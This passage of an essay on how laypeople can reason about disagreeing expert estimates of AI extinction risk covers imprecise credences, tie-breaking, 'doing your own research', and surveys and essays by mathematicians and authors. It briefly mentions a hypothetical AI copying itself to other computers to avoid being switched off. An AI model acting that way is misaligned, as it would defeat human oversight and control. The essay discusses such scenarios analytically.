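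The permissive rule can cause trouble when choices come one after another. Suppose the precaution has two stages that cost 0.5 each, and it works only if you complete both. Once you have paid for the first, the second is worth buying if the risk is above 0.5%, but since the range includes 0.1%, the rule also lets you stop. You would then have paid 0.5 for no protection, which is worse than never starting, whatever the risk. Elga used a pair of bets with a similar structure to argue that imprecise credences are irrational. According to the encyclopedia, critics replied that some decision rules avoid the problem, and Elga has accepted this.

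Both rules also depend on how well the precaution works. If it removed only a tenth of the risk, it would be worth taking only if the risk of extinction were above 10%, so the researcher who puts that risk at 5% would reject it too. If it made extinction more likely, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect of restrictions on AI development, even the most alarmed researcher should oppose it.

### Doing nothing, or following the most alarmed expert

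Critics can object that suspending judgment favours carrying on as before, because people who have no view about a danger rarely take precautions against it. Anyone who takes no precautions makes the same choice as someone who is sure that the risk is below 1%. The permissive rule allows this without requiring any reason to think that the risk is so low.

A defender of suspending judgment can reply that it does not make inaction the default. Jurors in a criminal trial must acquit if they are not convinced of guilt, because the law deliberately puts the burden of proof on the prosecution. For AI, people disagree about who bears the burden. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on people who want restrictions, so they set aside possible reasons the estimates might be too low. The concerned group in the adversarial collaboration placed it on anyone who calls the technology safe. A layperson who suspends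 judgment about the risk still has to decide which of them is right about the burden.

The opposite objection to the worst-case rule is that it lets the most alarmed expert decide. Suppose the precaution cost 60. Only the researcher who said 70% would think it worth buying, and someone who used the average of 23.8% would pay at most 23.8. Someone following the worst-case rule would still buy it, because 60 is less than 70, even if a thousand other researchers said 0.1%.

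The layperson could leave out estimates that are not credible, but knows of no reason to consider the researcher who estimates 70% less credible than the others. Using the midpoint of the range would reduce the influence of the highest estimate, but the midpoint is about 35%, and the layperson would again be acting on a single number.

### Why the range may not narrow

A layperson who waits for new evidence may not see the range narrow. Evidence like that in the pooling example, which is ten times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it will not, would widen the range from 0.1%–70% to about 1%–96%. Equally strong evidence in the other direction would change it to about 0.01%–19%. That range is narrower in percentage points, but in both cases the odds at the top remain about 2,300 times the odds at the bottom.

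The evidence could still settle whether to take the precaution that costs 1. Raising the whole range of probabilities above 1% would take evidence about ten times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. Lowering the whole range below 1% would take evidence about 230 times as likely if AI won't cause extinction as if it will.

In extreme cases, evidence does not move the range at all. Vallinder discusses a coin about which you know nothing, so your credence in heads covers everything between 0 and 1. You toss it a thousand times and get 500 heads. The coin now looks fair, but your credence still covers that whole range, because for any credence you name, some possible starting opinion would change so little in response to the tosses that it would end there. Philosophers call this belief inertia. James Joyce, who defends imprecise credences, accepts it in cases of such deep ignorance.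 Vallinder argues that it would affect nearly all our beliefs if the range included every opinion compatible with our evidence.

Bradley (2022) replies in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that belief inertia does not affect a large class of imprecise credences. Leaving out the most stubborn starting opinions can make learning possible again. But people who adopted a range to avoid going beyond their evidence need a reason to leave those opinions out, and the evidence doesn't provide one.

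A range of credences can also widen when you learn something. Philosophers call this dilation. Suppose someone writes a claim you know nothing about on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. They don't let you see which side is heads. Before the toss, your credence in heads is 50%. The coin lands with the claim facing up, so it has landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false. Since you have no idea which, your credence in heads now runs from 0 to 1. Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that losing opinions this way is not unique to imprecise credences.

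The layperson probably couldn't narrow the range much by dropping researchers whose predictions fail, because some people near each end would remain. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-run risk. Dropping researchers this way is similar to a proposal the encyclopedia mentions for belief inertia, which discards starting opinions under which the observed evidence was very unlikely.

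On McGrath's account, suspending judgment makes sense only if the layperson can expect to judge better later, so the case for it is weaker if experts are likely to keep disagreeing. A layperson who expects experts' estimates to stay far apart can remain agnostic about the risk, but still has to decide whether to take precautions while they can work.

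## Falling back on one's own reasoning

Laypeople can also think the question through themselves if they can't choose between the experts, distrust the average of the experts' estimates and still have to decide about precautions. This would add little if there were only one authority, but when authorities contradict each other, a modest ability to tell good arguments from bad might be enough to favor one side.

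### Breaking a tie

Suppose two authorities each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 1,000 questions, both will be right on about 810 and both wrong on about 10. They will disagree on the other 180 or so, and each will be right on about half of those. A layperson who tosses a coin to choose between them will also get about 90 of the 180 right.

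Suppose the layperson is right 60% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the authorities'. If they side with whichever authority agrees with them, they get 108 of the 180 disputed questions right, which raises the score over all 1,000 questions from 900 to 918. Someone much less reliable than either authority can therefore do slightly better than both, provided they use their own judgment only to break ties.

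This works only if the layperson is right 60% of the time on the disputed questions, which an overall record of 60% does not guarantee. They might get 510 of the 820 undisputed questions right and only 90 of the 180 disputed ones. That is still 600 out of 1,000, but no better than the coin on the disputed questions. If experts disagree mainly about questions with a tempting wrong answer, the layperson may do worse than the coin.

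The layperson's judgment may also add nothing if the authorities have already taken account of everything the layperson knows. This depends on whether they announce verdicts or probabilities. Suppose the odds on a yes-or-no question start out even, and the layperson has one reason for answering yes, which multiplies the odds by 1.5. Both authorities know this reason. One also has private evidence that favours yes by 9 to 1, and the other has equally strong private evidence for no. If they announce verdicts, they say "yes" and "no", because the layperson's reason is too weak to change either answer. The layperson can then use it to break the tie, and reaches 60% for yes. If they announce probabilities, they say 93% and 14%. The geometric mean of their odds already gives 60%, because both estimates include the layperson's reason. Counting it again would give 69%, which is too high.

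Experts' probabilities of extinction probably already reflect the off-switch argument, so lowering their pooled estimate because of it would count it twice. Even an independent judgment that was 60% reliable would only move the four researchers' mean of 23.8% down to about 17% or up to about 32%.

Preemptionists and total-evidence theorists can both accept this arithmetic, but they disagree about whether a layperson may assume the 60%. Total-evidence theorists let you rely on your own reasoning when the experts' reports cancel out, while preemptionists hold that disagreement among experts gives you no new ground for trusting that reasoning. Even a preemptionist could let you use a record of being right on 60% of past questions that divided the experts, because a track record is a domain-independent reason, but nobody has such a record for human extinction.

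### Huemer's case against thinking for yourself

Huemer's *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* defines critical thinking as judging arguments on their merits and giving no weight to who endorses them. Huemer compares this with following the experts by imagining two measuring devices, one right 80% of the time and the other 60%. If you could use only one, you would choose the more accurate one, even if the other were your own eyes.

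Huemer uses a similar comparison to support his advice to suspend judgment where experts disagree. He argues that you gain nothing from studying the arguments if you reach no conclusion, and that you should not trust any conclusion you do reach. The experts had more information and time than you and still could not agree, so a typical expert is unreliable on the issue, and you are unlikely to be more reliable.

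The tie-break example shows a gap in this argument. The layperson is much less reliable than either authority overall, but is right on 60% of the disputed questions, while each authority is right on only half. This is because the disputed questions are the ones on which one authority has made a mistake, whereas the layperson's mistakes are spread over all 1,000 questions. Huemer's conclusion therefore follows if experts disagree because the question is hard for everyone, but not if one of them has made a mistake that a layperson could catch. For extinction risk, the difficulty of the question seems the better explanation, since the two sides in the adversarial collaboration examined each other's arguments for weeks and found no such mistake.

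Huemer also considers weighing your own impression alongside the experts'. Yours should count for less than a typical expert's, so it should get very little weight once you have heard from many experts. An ideal reasoner would still gain something by including it, but Huemer thinks the gain is too small to justify the risk of overconfidence.

Huemer also uses the example of a student who has passed a course in critical thinking, carefully studied a debate in moral philosophy and reached a conclusion. Few people would adopt the conclusion on the student's word. Huemer asks why the student's careful thinking should give the student a good reason to believe it if it doesn't give you one. The student can reply that you have heard only the conclusion, not the arguments, but this reply is weaker once the student learns that many equally careful people have studied the same arguments and disagreed.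 A layperson can ask a similar question about AI: how far would they change their own estimate of extinction risk if a neighbour read about AI for a month and settled on 2%?

Vaidya (2013) objects that nobody can rationally accept a claim without at least minimal critical thinking. Someone who wants to follow most experts must still decide who counts as an expert and what a survey measured. This is a good defence of thinking critically about the experts, but Huemer mainly argues against thinking through the issue oneself instead of relying on them.

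Huemer allows exceptions. You may have to think for yourself about a personal decision that no expert has written about. You may also do better than the experts if a question is fairly easy and many of them have not seriously tried to answer it, perhaps because of bias. Possible bias is not enough, because ordinary people are biased too. A critic of the AI companies might claim this second exception because the companies' researchers have careers to protect. But the critic would also have to show that the question is easy for anyone without such a career, and people outside the industry disagree about extinction risk too.

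### Doing your own research

*Do your own research!* (Levy, 2022) points out that people who reject official accounts often work hard at their own research. During the pandemic, some online groups opposed to masks analysed raw infection figures and held tutorials on how to do so. Levy thinks this research helped lead them astray, because they lacked the training to interpret what they found. He expects people who rely on themselves to do worse than if they trusted a reliable authority, and no better than if they trusted an unreliable one.

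Levy's argument is mainly about subjects on which experts agree. He also discusses Tetlock's finding that experts predicted economic and political events no more reliably than non-experts. Extinction risk is more like economics and politics than physics, because forecasters don't quickly learn whether they were right. But if experts and laypeople are equally poor at predicting it, a layperson gains no accuracy by switching from the experts' views to their own.

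When people meet competing views, Levy recommends what he calls shallow research, reading reliable sources written for non-experts to decide whom to trust. For example, to answer the Holocaust denier David Irving, you can read a book by the historian Richard Evans, who has the consensus of historians behind him, instead of searching the German archives. On extinction risk, such reading mostly shows that reputable people hold a range of views, which the layperson already knew.

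Levy is more favourable to research that aims at understanding. School pupils whose experiment contradicts Hooke's law, which relates the stretch of a spring to the force on it, assume they made a mistake but may still learn something about springs. A layperson could read about AI for the same reason, to understand why one researcher says 5% and another 70%. Since the experts have no agreed answer, the layperson would keep to the pooled estimate or the range, and treat a strong urge to abandon it as a likely sign of their own error.

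*Do Your Own Research* (Ballantyne, Celniker and Dunning, 2022) explains why this urge can be so strong. Competent research depends on training, feedback and other support that beginners often don't know they lack. In an experiment by Sanchez and Dunning, participants played the role of doctor and diagnosed patients from imperfect information about symptoms. They started cautiously, but after a few diagnoses their confidence rose far above their accuracy, an effect the experimenters called the "beginner's bubble".

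Beginners also stop gathering evidence too soon. People who see a coin land heads five times out of five tend to feel ready to judge whether it is fair, although five tosses are too few. Someone whose first five videos about AI all predict disaster may likewise feel ready to judge the risk, even though the website recommended those videos to hold their attention.

Ballantyne and colleagues recommend "humble inquiry", in which you ask whether you are competent to answer a question before you try, but they do not tell people to stop doing research. They also acknowledge that professional scientists generalise from small samples and look for evidence that confirms their views. A layperson might fairly trust experts on extinction less on the grounds that they also lack feedback and may have a bubble of their own, but this doesn't make the layperson any more competent.

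*Playing the expert doing your own research as epistemic cosplay* (2023) finds the case for doing your own research most plausible when experts disagree about something of immediate practical importance. It also defends patients who read about their illness, on the grounds that they know more than the doctor about their own history and preferences. Few laypeople have comparable private knowledge about extinction risk. Their preferences help determine which precautions they would accept, but are not evidence of how probable extinction is.

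### Two mathematicians

Some people outside AI research reason far better than most, and two of them, Timothy Gowers and Sergiu Klainerman, wrote about extinction risk in October 2026. Gowers won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and Klainerman works on the stability of black holes.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) describes how his thinking about the subject changed. He had agreed to advise a new institute that applies mathematics to AI safety because he did not know how worried to be, not because he was an expert. He divides any big debate into layers. The bottom layer contains the objections that occur to people straight away, the next contains the standard replies, the one after that contains the replies to those, and so on. Until recently, he says, his objections came from the bottom layer. In January 2025, for instance,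 he argued to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that an AI could not want to kill everyone unless it had wants.

Gowers also admits that he had avoided reading about the risk because he feared it would leave him with responsibilities he did not want. He asks only that people who dismiss the risk for bottom-layer reasons learn the replies to those reasons and look for answers to them. He does not try to persuade readers of any particular view.

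Klainerman calls the fear of extinction "widely exaggerated" and argues mainly by analogy. For about seventy years, biologists have tried to make self-replicating life from ordinary chemicals. They have produced many of the components, but have not got them to sustain one another. Klainerman thinks AI that improves itself without human help is a harder goal, since nobody has seen an example of it, whereas living things are everywhere. People set the objectives for existing AI systems, but great scientific advances often change the objective itself. Klainerman thinks people who predict an explosion of machine intelligence must explain how an AI could do this.

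A reader could accept all of this and still worry, because companies might build AI that people cannot control even if human engineers make every important improvement. Klainerman recognises the fear of losing control, and responds that companies should build useful tools instead of trying to surpass people. This advice leaves open how dangerous an AI that surpasses people would be if a company built one anyway.

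Gowers reports being very uncertain, and Klainerman attacks confident predictions and one mechanism behind them, so their essays do not flatly contradict each other. But both have watched AI make extraordinary progress in their own subject, and they have drawn different lessons from it. Klainerman puts the burden of proof on people who predict an explosion, while Gowers thinks people who dismiss the danger must answer the replies to their objections. The concerned group and the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration differed in much the same way. Great ability in mathematics evidently does not settle where the burden lies, so an ordinary reader should not expect to settle it with a few days of hard thought.

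In September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president about the danger from AI. *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026) says that mathematicians can see "independently" of the AI companies that the speed of development is very worrying. *Misplaced trust in expertise* warns against people who give authoritative advice outside their own field. The mathematicians have a good answer to that warning when they discuss speed, because they can see for themselves how AI handles problems they understand. Their training gives them less authority on whether a much more capable AI would kill everyone.

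### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured the views of members of the public before and after they heard the arguments. Nate Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky. On 11 March 2026, he spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on the book's case that sufficiently advanced AI threatens everyone with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had gathered from colleagues and others. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

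Before and after the event, attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 of the about 180 people present.

The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which makes the change look larger than it was. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The changes depended strongly on how much people said they already knew about the arguments. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about them.

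| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The groups had started with similar estimates, so the event seems to have created the differences. Newcomers may have moved most because they had the most to learn. They also gained the most confidence, an average of 0.8 points on a five-point scale after about an hour. Kestin and Soares think the link between changed estimates and increased confidence suggests that people were updating their beliefs. But a beginner's bubble would produce the same link, and the survey could not measure whether anyone had become more accurate. The fall among self-described experts comes from only two people.

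The sample was also unusual, because it consisted of people who had chosen to attend a talk on a book with that title. Their median before the talk was already 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. The speaker also co-wrote the study. Most importantly, no other audience spent the same amount of time listening to a sceptic, so the study can't separate the effect of good arguments from the effect of hearing mainly one side.

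### Advice to judge the arguments

In *But experts don’t all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that readers look at the arguments on both sides and judge for themselves, because "the quality of argumentation mostly speaks for itself". They recommend considering why experts disagree only afterwards, if at all.

If it were so easy to see which arguments are better, the participants in the adversarial collaboration should have moved closer together. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that some of those participants judged badly, but then a layperson, with less time and training, has even more reason to worry about doing the same. LeCun's supporters could also tell readers to judge the arguments for themselves, and be just as confident that readers would side with them.

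The supplement also contains an argument that a layperson can assess more easily. Experts in a mature technical field rarely disagree this much about how their own machines work, so the disagreement suggests that the field is immature. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this immaturity is not reassuring, because companies "grow" AI systems by training them and can make them more powerful without understanding how they work inside. Immaturity is often reassuring in other fields. Physicists, for example, were nowhere near building a nuclear bomb while they were still arguing about the basic properties of matter, because nobody can build one without understanding it.

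This is a good reason not to find the disagreement comforting, but it doesn't show who is right. If the field is as immature as alchemy once was, the worried experts have the same poor understanding as their colleagues, and their prediction that everyone will die needs as much support as a prediction that nobody will. Yudkowsky and Soares might answer that people who don't understand a machine are more likely to build it badly than well. That is true of rockets, but experts disagree about whether a badly built AI would kill everyone or just fail as a product.

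### Smaller questions

Judging whether extinction is likely requires knowledge from several fields and a way to weigh it all together, but a layperson can answer many smaller questions just by reading carefully. For example, some people argue that AI can't kill anyone because killing is illegal. A layperson can reject this argument without knowing anything about AI, because people commit murder even though it is illegal.

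A layperson can also check whether an expert has answered an objection, which is part of the first of Goldman's five kinds of evidence. Suppose the researcher who puts extinction risk at 0.1% relies on people being able to switch AI off, and a critic objects that an AI could first copy itself to other computers. Judging whether an AI could do this takes expertise, but a layperson can find out in an afternoon's reading whether the researcher has replied to the critic and whether the reply addresses the objection.

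A layperson can also check quotations and figures. Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement gives Hinton's "independent personal assessment" as more than 50%, while Axios reports 10% to 20%. A reader who notices the difference can look up what Hinton said. The word "independent" suggests that the higher figure may be Hinton's view before he allows for other experts' opinions. If so, Hinton also has to decide what to believe when experts disagree, and he moves his estimate a long way towards his colleagues' views.

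Preemption permits some of these checks, since Grundmann lets a layperson use plain contradictions against an expert. It is less clear whether preemption permits noticing an unanswered objection. An expert may ignore an objection because it is foolish or because they are busy, and a layperson may need some grasp of the subject to tell whether it matters.

Such a check should therefore change an expert's weight, but usually not by much. If the layperson halves the weight of the researcher who estimated 0.1% for never answering the critic, the weighted mean of the four estimates rises from 23.8% to 27.2%. If the researcher who estimated 70% has also ignored a serious objection, and the layperson halves that weight too, the mean falls to 20.0%. Checking only one of the two would have raised or lowered the mean depending on which one the layperson chose.
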